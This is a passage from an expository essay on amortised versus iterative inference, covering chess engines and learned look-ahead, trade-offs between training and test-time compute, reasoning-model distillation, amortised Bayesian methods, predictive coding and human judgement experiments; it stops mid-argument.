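AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). To choose a move in training, the program searches:

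1. It starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high probability or have done well so far, until it reaches a new position.
2. The network evaluates the new position.
3. The program updates the average result of every move on the path.
4. It repeats this hundreds of times and favours the move it has visited most.

Then the program trains the network on the outcome of the search. Suppose the policy gave a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the sacrifice did well in the search and received 60% of the visits. Training pushes the policy from 5% towards 60%. It also adjusts the value estimate towards the final result of the game. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network then learns. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this an amplification process. It can take a network from random moves to superhuman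 play without learning from human games.

A network trained on the results of these searches can play without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained one to play chess this way in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion examples and took the equivalent of 8,864 days (about 24 years) on a single processor.

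The largest transformer has 270 million weights. Given a position and one candidate move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate of that move's value. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times, and plays the move with the highest prediction. It never examines the opponent's replies.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, a level Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster. It could not have done this by looking up positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in their tests also appeared in the training data.

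Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, whose ratings are not comparable with those from Lichess.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search steps per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
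| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

A difference in ratings translates into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. AlphaZero's policy alone should score about 2% against AlphaZero with search. The policy of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, should score about 4% against Leela with search. The transformer should score about 9% against Stockfish, its teacher. It nearly matches AlphaZero with search on puzzles, but its expected score in games against that system is only 27%. These comparisons are rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they receive.

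Some of the transformer's weaknesses come from having no plan. In a completely won position, several moves may have a predicted winning chance of nearly 100%. The program can then start one way of finishing the game, switch to another on the next move, and fail to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish when the program's top five moves all scored above 99%, so some of its moves depended on search. The network also receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

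The transformer's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. They also say their networks are too slow to be practical in computer tournaments. It is unclear whether a larger network would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

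### What happens inside a single pass

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as playing without explicit search, but a network could still learn to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that stores separate information for each square of the board. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved in a single pass but a weaker network did not.

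For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that calls for a different move. They ran the network on both versions, copied the information about one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the network's answer changed. The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important. In the tenth layer, copying its information had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the information for the most sensitive unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%.

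They also found a component that passes information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a simple program to read the player's second move from the network's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

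The three findings are strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in hard tactical puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which is what most people mean by search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. When there were two good lines, disrupting the squares of one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although the fourth was hard to read. How far ahead the network looked depended strongly on the type of position.

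The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these led to a forced checkmate. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found were present in these puzzles too, but the right move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal state away from caution, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

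They checked whether the training signal was to blame by running the search used in training on the same puzzles. That search would have given the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. So training would have taught the network the right answer if such positions had come up, but most likely they never did. The network played cautiously, which is usually sensible in chess but is a mistake in these positions. This is the same kind of error the insect learner made when it used one weight for every sample size. The full Leela engine finds the right moves when it has enough search at run time.

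Some people think the distinction between searching and applying a learned mapping matters for AI safety. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) calls a system a direct optimiser if it works out the best action afresh in each situation, and an amortised one if it applies a learned mapping. Hybrids such as AlphaGo do both. Given enough computation, a direct optimiser can do things unlike anything it did before. Millidge expects an amortised system to stay closer to its past behaviour, so its main danger is generalising badly, and thinks networks with a fixed number of steps are unlikely to contain powerful optimisers. Commenters on the post objected that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires, that scaling laws measured on familiar data may not predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, and that people can easily build a searching agent around a trained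 network. The work on Leela gives each side a little support, because a fixed network did learn to look ahead, but only a few moves. The objection about agents seems the most important in practice, because it applies even if Millidge is right about single networks.

### Exchange rates

Jones measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method and varied the amount of search they could do when playing. On a 9 × 9 board, networks trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much at run time. Once search is down to one step per move, further training can't replace any more of it.

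Training usually takes more computation than search, so this trade reduces the total only if the system makes enough moves. Suppose training takes as much computation as a million moves of search. Ten times as much training adds the equivalent of nine million moves and saves 14/15 of the computation for each later move, so it saves computation overall only after about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected a little run-time computation to replace a lot of training, and was surprised that the rate was so close to even. Jones's explanation is that a search at run time has to improve only one answer, whereas training has to improve the answers to every position that might come up.

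In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson examined five ways of making this trade in AI systems more generally. Their rule of thumb, repeated in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can save roughly a factor of ten. They warned that the rate varies too much between techniques and fields for precise figures.

One technique is to train a smaller language model for longer. A rule from 2022 calls for about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per model weight, to get the best model from a fixed amount of training computation. But the rule leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards, which is less for a smaller model. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

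*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model can make several attempts at each question. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Making k attempts takes about 2Nk operations for each token of the answer. On a budget of 140 billion operations per answer token, a model with 70 billion weights can make one attempt, while a model with one billion can make 70.

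If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A small model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least one right answer in ten attempts 65% of the time. Ten attempts help less if some questions are harder than others. If the model is right half the time on a fifth of the questions and never right on the rest, its average is still 10%, but ten attempts raise its success rate only to 20%. Roberts and colleagues account for this by estimating how difficulty varies across questions.

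They fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million weights, on eight fairly simple tasks. When the budget included repeated attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than under the 20-token rule. They then trained such models and confirmed that these beat the ones chosen by the rule. The advantage persisted after further training on examples of good answers.

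In this case, more training lets a model make more attempts by reducing the computation each one takes, but it doesn't replace run-time computation. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when someone can tell which attempt that is. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but most everyday answers are harder to check.

### Reasoning models

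A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Every token requires another pass through the network, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes about a hundred times as much computation as an answer of 100 tokens. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the working behind correct answers more likely. Sandmann and colleagues compare this with chess, in that the model guides a search through possible lines of reasoning and is then trained on the successful ones.

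The method needs some successes to start from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) discusses theoretical arguments from 2025 that both such training and repeated attempts at run time can work only if the original model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

A small model can avoid part of this problem by learning from a large one, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek published detailed figures on this when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions, and trained several smaller models to imitate them. The next table shows their results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The last column is the score when the model answers each problem 64 times and its most common answer is used.

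| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Distilled, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | – |

Newer models have since surpassed these scores, but the comparisons are still informative. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the 7-billion model needs about a fifth as much computation per token, and it scores about 70% as high. With 64 attempts it scores higher than R1 does with one, but uses roughly twelve times as much computation as R1 if the answers are equally long. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion model by reinforcement learning alone. It scored 47.0%, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%, so imitating the results of a stronger model's search worked much better than learning from its own search.

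Distillation of this kind reduces the computation needed to answer a question, but the small models still write out long solutions. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to remove the written steps altogether. They had Llama 2, a 2023 model, answer questions with intermediate steps, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained it to give those answers directly. Training raised the accuracy of its direct answers from 30% to 98% on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, but brought no improvement on school mathematics problems that need several steps of arithmetic.

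Newer models can do more arithmetic without writing out the steps, so the boundary has probably moved since then. But some boundary likely remains, because a single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. Writing out the steps gets around this limit, since each token the model writes becomes input to its next pass.

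## Combining a fast learned answer with further computation

A learned answer can also be the starting point for further computation. A recognition model proposes an answer, and a check measures how well that answer explains the data. Further computation then improves the answer if the expected gain is worth the time.

Take the insect learner that had mostly seen single insects. From lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm it estimated a species mean of 13.06 cm, while the exact answer is 13.77 cm. To check an estimate μ, a program can work out the slope of the log of prior times likelihood:

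(10 − μ)/9 + (43 − 3μ)/4

At the learner's answer of 13.06 cm, the prior contributes −0.34 to the slope and the measurements contribute 0.95. The slope is therefore 0.61, so a higher estimate would fit better. If the program moves the estimate by half the slope each time, it goes to 13.37, 13.54, 13.64 and then 13.70 cm, coming within 0.1 cm of the exact answer in four steps. Starting from the prior mean of 10 cm would take seven steps, so the learner's answer saved three even though it was wrong.

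The calculation needs an explicit prior and likelihood. Nobody could check a network this way if it had learned from examples alone.

### Checking and correcting a network's answers

Statisticians often correct a network's answer by importance sampling. A program draws many values from the network's distribution and gives each one a weight:

weight = prior × likelihood / probability under the network

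Suppose the insect learner outputs 13.06 cm with the correct standard deviation of 1.08 cm. A draw of 15 cm then gets about six times the weight of a draw of 12 cm, and the weighted average of many draws is close to 13.77 cm. The weights also serve as a check, because if a few draws have almost all the weight, the network's distribution barely overlaps the posterior.

*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) uses this correction and points out that it suits networks trained on the log-probability of the truth, whose answers tend to be too wide. Answers that are too wide are easier to correct because a program can give surplus draws little weight, but it cannot reweight draws it never made. For the same reason, the check can miss a large error. If the trap holds two species and every draw lies near the mean of one of them, the weights can show no sign that the other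 is missing.

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, combine a neural network with two slower methods. They accept the network's answer if a summary of the data looks typical of the training data. Otherwise they reweight the network's draws and accept the result unless the largest weights dominate too strongly. If that check also fails, they run 2,048 short MCMC chains starting from the network's draws. They tried this on 8,526 data sets from mice, estimating how the chance of a correct response rises with stimulus strength.

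| Stage | Data sets received | Accepted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | – | 6 |
| Network alone | 8,526 | 7,213 | 0.4 |
| Reweighted draws | 1,313 | 1,215 | 4 |
| MCMC | 98 | 69 | 26 |

The full procedure took 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 2,217 minutes to run MCMC on every data set. Most of that time was spent on the last 98 data sets, 29 of which still needed longer runs. On three other problems, the procedure was 5 to 120 times faster than MCMC alone.

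The first check is the weakest because it examines the data rather than the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a good answer is not guaranteed even when the data resemble the training data, and the answers accepted at this stage were somewhat less accurate than those accepted later. In two of the four problems, the network's rejected draws were still useful, because MCMC chains converged sooner when started from them than from random points.

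### Training a network to be refined

In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) trained a network and a refinement procedure together. The network supplies a starting answer for each item of data, and a fixed number of steps then refines it to raise the evidence lower bound for that item. They scored the answer after refinement and traced the effect of each weight back through all the steps, so the network learned to supply starting points from which refinement works well.

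The test used short artificial sequences from a known source, for which the lowest possible loss was about 19.63 natural-log units. The network alone had a loss of 21.77, and 20 refinement steps from a random start gave 22.33. Combining the two gave 20.13, which removes about three quarters of the network's excess over the minimum.

Refinement helped much less when it was added only after training. On a collection of questions from the website Yahoo, 40 refinement steps lowered the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary variational autoencoder only from 62.7 to 62.3, while a model trained with refinement reached 60.4. But without a limit on the size of the training signal during combined training, the system came to rely on refinement and the network's starting points became poor.

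*Amortized Variational Inference* notes that reducing the amortisation gap takes extra computation at run time. A user can decide case by case whether to do this computation. In *ELPAC* (2026), a method for estimating what stage patients have reached, 50 refinement steps improved the staging of real patients by 13.6% over the network's single pass.

Training can also speed up the refinement. In *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), a network takes the current estimate and its slope and returns a better estimate. For the three insects, the ideal rule divides the slope by 0.861, which moves the estimate from 13.06 to 13.77 cm in one step.

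### Hybrid predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might carry out such refinement. It describes the visual system as a stack of layers, each of which predicts the activity of the layer below, while the lowest predicts the image itself. The network adjusts its activity to shrink the differences between predictions and actual activity, called prediction errors. Its objective is the variational free energy, which is the evidence lower bound with the sign reversed. With normal distributions and a single best guess μ, this comes down to

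F = (x − f(μ))² / 2σₓ² + (μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀² + constant

Here x is the data, f(μ) is its predicted value, μ₀ is the prior mean, and the two σ² are the variances. In the insect example, reducing F step by step is the same calculation that moved the estimate from 13.06 cm towards 13.77 cm.

Standard predictive coding repeats this process from scratch for every image, which takes time. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid predictive coding*, add a second set of connections that run upwards and supply a starting guess:

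1. The image passes once up through the layers, and each layer receives an initial guess.
2. Each layer predicts the one below, and the network adjusts all the guesses to reduce the prediction errors. It repeats this up to 100 times, or stops early once the average squared error falls below 0.005.
3. The downward connections change so as to predict better. The upward connections change so that next time the initial guess will be closer to the final one.

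If the initial guess for the insects is 13.06 cm and the network settles on 13.77 cm, the upward connections learn from the difference of 0.71 cm. The slow process trains the fast one, much as AlphaZero's search trains its policy. Tschantz and colleagues consider the scheme biologically plausible mainly because each connection changes according to locally available activity and errors.

The experimenters tested the hybrid network on images of handwritten digits. With 100 iterations per image, the standard and hybrid networks were equally accurate. With 10, the standard network failed to learn at all, while the hybrid network did about as well as before. With the early stopping rule on, the hybrid network needed fewer and fewer iterations as training went on, until the upward pass alone was enough. The number of iterations rose sharply again when the experimenters switched to digits the network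 had not yet seen. The slow process also helped when data were scarce. After training on only 100 images, the full network still classified well, but its upward pass alone did poorly.

The result with 10 iterations is less impressive because the top layer received the correct label for every training image, whereas people seldom get a label for everything they see. Tschantz and colleagues explain that such labels can train the upward connections even when the slow process is inaccurate.

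The stopping rule can also end the computation on a wrong answer. Just after the switch to new digits, the network brought its errors below the threshold but still misclassified the digits. A small error means only that the network has found an explanation that fits the image, which may not be the correct one.

### Fast and slow processing in vision

In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each one contained an animal. Electrical activity on the scalp began to differ between the two kinds of photograph about 150 milliseconds after the flash. That is enough time for a feedforward sweep, in which signals pass once from the eyes through successive visual areas, but it leaves little time for repeated rounds of prediction and correction. One sweep seems enough to recognise a clearly visible object or get the gist of a scene.

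Tschantz and colleagues propose that the feedforward sweep performs amortised inference, and that recurrent processing, in which signals travel back and forth between and within brain areas, performs iterative inference. They cite studies that found more recurrent activity when objects were partly hidden, degraded or ambiguous.

Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues measured a delay of this kind in macaques in 2019. They collected images in which monkeys and people recognised the object but the feedforward networks of the time did not. The object's identity became readable from neurons in a late visual area about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images in which the networks also recognised it.

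This is good evidence that hard images get extra processing, but it does not establish what the processing is. Some researchers think vision maps images directly to useful properties, such as what an object is and where, while others think it tests possible explanations against a model of how scenes produce images. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, bring together researchers from both schools, who suspect that the brain uses some unknown mixture of the two. They warn that either kind of system can be feedforward or recurrent, so the brain might use the extra 30 milliseconds to check predictions or to run a few more steps of the same learned mapping. Kar and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks matched the late responses better than shallower ones did, which fits the second possibility.

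Hybrid predictive coding predicts more specifically that recurrent activity dies away once the initial guess explains the image. But Tschantz and colleagues add that the eyes are always moving and the input is always changing, so the activity should never stop completely. This makes the prediction hard to test.

### Deciding when to think longer

Refining every answer would waste time, so a system needs a rule for stopping. *PriorGuide* (2025), which adapts trained networks to new priors, recommends adding computation until the output no longer changes. In *CoRefine* (2026), a small controller uses a language model's confidence to decide whether the model should try again, and it stops after 2.7 rounds on average. In one test on problems from the 2024 AIME, CoRefine took 12% less time than generating 20 answers and choosing the most common. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 90.0% compared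 with 90.6%.

Ideally the rule would also depend on how much a better answer matters. More thinking is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the time it takes. Calculating this exactly could take longer than the thinking itself, but a network can learn to decide in a single pass.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained one to do so. The task was a maze of 16 squares with a hidden goal. After finding the goal, the player was moved to a random square and had to get back to the goal, repeating this as many times as possible in 20 seconds. Then the walls and the goal changed.

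At each turn the network could either move one square, which took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, or perform a "rollout", which took 120. In a rollout, it simulated up to eight moves using its own policy and a learned model of the maze, then received those moves as input, along with whether they had reached the goal. A rollout therefore saves time if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

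The network had to learn when to use rollouts. After eight million practice episodes, about 30% of its choices were rollouts. It collected fewer rewards when Jensen and colleagues prevented rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned when rollouts were useful. After a successful rollout, the network was more likely to make the first move it had simulated, and after an unsuccessful one it was less likely to.

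They also gave the task to 94 people and estimated how long each person thought before each move. Both the people and the network thought more when the goal was further away and before the first move of a new route. Human thinking time had a correlation of 0.186 with the network's probability of a rollout, but a stronger correlation of 0.272 with distance to the goal alone. After controlling for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, or about half a percent of the variation. The network therefore explains why people think longer far from the goal, but explains little else about their thinking times.

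Networks performed fewer rollouts as they trained, and smaller networks often performed more than larger ones. Learned answers thus replaced planning to the extent that practice and capacity allowed. Jensen and colleagues suspect that animals plan mainly because learning a good immediate response to every situation would take far too much experience. In support of this, their participants did well straight after reading the instructions, without millions of practice mazes.

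This network controls only how much computation to do. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network that selects what to compute. In one task, people had 15 seconds to plan a route through a branching diagram and collect points. Each point value was visible only while they looked at it. Both the people and the network tended to explore branches that had already yielded many points. People often looked back one step, but the network did not. Gaze is an imperfect measure of thought here, because people were looking partly just to read the numbers.

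A brain that makes such decisions well needs some measure of its own uncertainty. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, find widespread evidence that the brain represents uncertainty about the quantity on which a decision depends, but too little behavioural evidence that it does so for all the other variables involved in perception. Representing uncertainty about that one quantity may be enough to decide whether to keep thinking about a question, but probably not to work out which part of an answer needs more work.

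### Training at the moment of need

All these schemes begin with a network trained in advance. German, Cui and colleagues (2023) propose in *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* that people often train a network when the task arrives. Someone asked to sort pictures of rabbits, tractors and unicorns has probably never practised this, and the features that separate rabbits from tractors differ from those that separate rabbits from squirrels. On their "runtime learning" hypothesis, the person recalls or imagines a few clear examples of each category and quickly trains a small network on them. This could also explain how people handle questions that no earlier training covered.

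In their first experiment, German and colleagues showed people handwritten digits for a tenth of a second and had them identify each one. They then picked the 20 images that people had classified fastest and the 20 slowest. Artificial neural networks trained on the fast images (plus shifted and rotated copies) recognised new digits better than networks trained on 20 random images. Networks trained on all 320 images in the experiment did only 5% better than those trained on the fast images.

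The main evidence comes from reaction times. Networks trained on the 20 fast images were most confident about the images that people classified quickly, and they matched human reaction times better than networks trained on random images or on all 320. The results were the same in a second experiment with Devanagari characters, which were new to the participants. German and colleagues say that a better match from the full set, or an equally good one from random images, would have counted against their hypothesis.

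A third experiment trained people directly. Those who practised on 20 "good" Devanagari characters later classified 51.3% of new ones correctly, compared with 36% for those who practised on "bad" ones. Guessing would give 25%. This shows that people learn well from a few clear examples, but German and colleagues acknowledge that participants saw the examples on a screen rather than recalling them from memory.

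The reaction times are weaker evidence than they seem. The experimenters used human reaction times to choose the good images, and that choice explains some of the match, although they argue that there were too few of these images to explain all of it. A bigger problem is that the "full set" contained only 320 images, while adults have been reading digits for decades. The experiments therefore did not compare runtime learning with the real alternative, a mapping learned over a lifetime, which might also respond fastest to typical digits.

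Other observations would separate the two more clearly.

| Observation | Mapping learned in advance | Runtime learning |
|---|---|---|
| First answers to a new combination of familiar categories | As fast as later ones, if earlier training covers the task | Slower, unless people have time to prepare |
| Effect of seeing a few odd examples just beforehand | Small | Answers shift towards those examples |
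| Where errors occur | On questions that were rare in past experience | On items unlike the examples recalled |

Some evidence bears on the first row. People who switch between tasks are slower just after a switch, and advance warning reduces the delay. German and colleagues cite this as a sign of preparation, but most such experiments use tasks people already know, so people may be preparing by retrieving a stored rule.

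The second row could also mislead, because people might compare each new item with the examples they recall, without training anything. A network capable of in-context learning would be even harder to rule out, because its answers would also depend on the recalled examples, even though its weights would not change. Behaviour alone might not distinguish this from runtime learning. Researchers would have to find out whether connections in the brain change after a person hears a new question and before they give the first answer.

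## Evidence from human judgement: reused answers and systematic errors

The most modest version of the claim is that people reuse the results of earlier thinking. Psychologists can test this in a few minutes by asking two related questions and checking whether the first answer affects the second. Learned mappings are harder to detect, and the best evidence for them comes from people's mistakes.

### Officers who might defect

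Gershman and Goodman described a small army to their participants. A general commands two officers, one of whom has two subordinates, and the enemy is trying to bribe them all. The general defects with probability 0.5. Everybody else defects with probability 0.7 if their direct superior has defected, and 0.3 otherwise. For each of six questions, participants saw what some of the officers had done, guessed whether another had defected, and rated their confidence.

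One of the questions formed part of a larger one. As an illustration, suppose both subordinates have defected, and the smaller question is whether their superior has too. Before any evidence the superior's chance of defecting is 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

The larger question is whether the general has defected, given that the general's other direct subordinate has also defected. Someone who remembers 0.845 can skip the first part of the calculation:

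1. The general has defected with probability 0.7 if the superior has, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The average is 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3, or 0.638.
2. The other officer's defection is 0.7/0.3 times as likely if the general has defected. This raises the odds from 1.76 to 4.11, which is a probability of 0.804.

If the person's first answer was too low, at 0.65, the same steps give 0.748. A person who reuses an answer therefore also reuses its error, and Gershman and Goodman looked for this effect.

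In their first experiment, half of the 146 participants answered the smaller question before the larger one, and the other half answered it afterwards. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the smaller question through the calculation and compared the result with that person's answer to the larger question. The correlation was 0.28 when the smaller question came first and −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it came later.

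A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers, but reuse could hardly produce a strong one here. In the illustration, first answers between 0.5 and 1 lead to second answers between 0.70 and 0.845, so a little noise in the confidence ratings would hide most of the effect. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). Gershman and Goodman also asked a control question with the same structure as the larger one, but with no smaller question that answered part of it, and found no correlation in either group.

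The second experiment measured speed. Another 134 people made quick choices without rating their confidence, and Gershman and Goodman analysed the 103 who chose the more likely answer to the larger question. They compared each person's response times on the larger question and the control question. People who had already answered the smaller question were reliably faster on the larger one. The other group had no reliable advantage, and the difference between the groups was significant.

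These results do not show how people first work out an answer. Gershman and Goodman simulated someone who imagines a few dozen cases, stores the proportion in which the officer defects, and reuses that number. The simulation produced the same kind of correlation, so sampling and reuse are compatible.

### What people carry over

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) tried to find out what people store. Participants imagined a friend looking at a photograph and mentioning one object in it, such as a table. They then had 20 seconds to estimate the chance that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Sometimes the question listed typical examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) before "any other object beginning with C", and sometimes it listed unlikely ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe).

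All these wordings describe the same probability, but people gave higher estimates after typical examples and lower ones after unlikely examples. Dasgupta and colleagues explain this by proposing that people run a form of MCMC in their heads. Someone who starts by imagining a chair beside the table easily thinks of other likely objects beginning with C, whereas someone who starts with a cow tends to move on to objects that begin with other letters, and so underestimates the probability.

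The second question was about objects beginning with C or R and listed no examples. In the first experiment, with 84 participants, people still gave lower answers to it if their first question had listed unlikely examples. Typical examples did not have a lasting effect in this experiment, but they did in the next one.

Each person's answers to the two questions also correlated, at 0.55 on average. This is weaker evidence of reuse, because someone who worked out both answers from scratch would also find "C or R" likely whenever C was likely. The effect of the examples is more convincing, since the wording of the first question does not affect the correct answer to the second.

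People might store the objects they imagined, or only their final estimate. Distraction during the first question, which makes people imagine fewer objects, should have opposite effects in the two cases. If people store the objects, they have fewer to reuse, so the first question should affect the second less. If they store only the estimate, the first question should affect the second more, because a short search stays close to its starting examples and gives a more biased estimate.

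In the second experiment, 80 people had to remember a string of digits during either the first question or the second. Half of the second questions were unrelated to the first, such as "T or R" after a question about C. The table shows the average size of the effect on the second answer, in standard deviations.

| Second question | Digits during first question | Digits during second question |
|---|---|---|
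| Contains the first | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated to the first | 0.42 | Not above zero |

The effect was largest when the questions were related and people were distracted during the first one. This fits the reuse of a stored estimate better than the reuse of stored objects. People also remembered the digits better during a second question that contained the first, so reuse apparently saved them effort.

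The conclusion that people store estimates is less secure than the finding that they reuse something. The conclusion depends mainly on the difference between 0.80 and 0.56, and some of the effects behind these averages were weak. The carry-over from unlikely examples, for instance, was significant only on a one-sided test. In a longer 2018 article with three experiments, the same four researchers again concluded that people store a summary of an earlier inference instead of the whole distribution.

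### Remembered answers or a general skill

A lookup table alone could have produced all of these results, since participants only had to carry a number from one question to another that contained the first, usually within minutes.

People can also build such a table over years. In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, Gershman (2022) describes how children learn to add. At first they count, and the time they take is proportional to the smaller of the two numbers. By the age of ten they remember the answers to some sums, and their times depend much less on the numbers. Similarly, people initially take longer to recognise an object the further it is tilted from its usual orientation, but this difference shrinks with practice.

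People may answer faster after practice because they remember answers or because they have learned a general skill, and testing them on new cases can show which. In 1989, Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker did this by showing people practised shapes at unpractised angles. Response times rose again with the distance from the nearest practised angle. The participants had apparently stored particular views and still had to mentally rotate a new view to match one of them. If they had learned a general mapping from any view to the right answer, they would have responded to the new angles about as quickly as to the old ones.

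### Two errors in opposite directions

Two common errors in human judgement seem to contradict each other, which makes them worth examining for signs of a learned mapping.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to the prior. In a well-known problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Many people conclude that the probability of a blue taxi is 80%, but Bayes' rule gives

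(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

Conservatism means giving too little weight to the evidence. In a task Ward Edwards used in the 1960s, there are two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 of them are red. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say between 70% and 80%.

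People could in principle commit both errors all the time by giving too little weight to both the prior and the evidence. To check, we can attach a weight to each:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The two bags are equally likely at the start, so the first term is zero. An answer of 75% then implies that b is about 0.32. Even if people ignored the base rate completely, the same b would give a taxi answer of at most 61%, and an answer of 80% would require b to be 1. People therefore seem to weigh evidence differently in different problems, and a theory has to explain why.

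Many answers neither follow Bayes' rule nor ignore the base rate entirely. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) tested people on a wide range of problems in abstract form. About 12% of the answers agreed with Bayes' rule, 5% ignored the base rate entirely, 25% fell between the two, and 57% lay outside that range. On average, people gave the base rate a weight of 0.45, where 0 means ignoring it.

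### A recognition model with too little capacity

In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that people have a recognition model trained to be as accurate as possible on average. Because its capacity is limited, it becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. The same person could then neglect base rates on some problems and evidence on others, depending on the kinds of problem they usually meet.

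A network with a single unit can illustrate the idea. It takes two probabilities as input, the base rate and the probability that the evidence would imply if the base rate were 50%. It subtracts 0.5 from each, multiplies each result by a fixed weight, adds the two together, and converts the total into a probability with the standard S-shaped function. Bayes' rule instead adds the log odds of the two probabilities. Log odds rise more steeply near 0% and 100%, so no single weight can be right for both weak and strong inputs.

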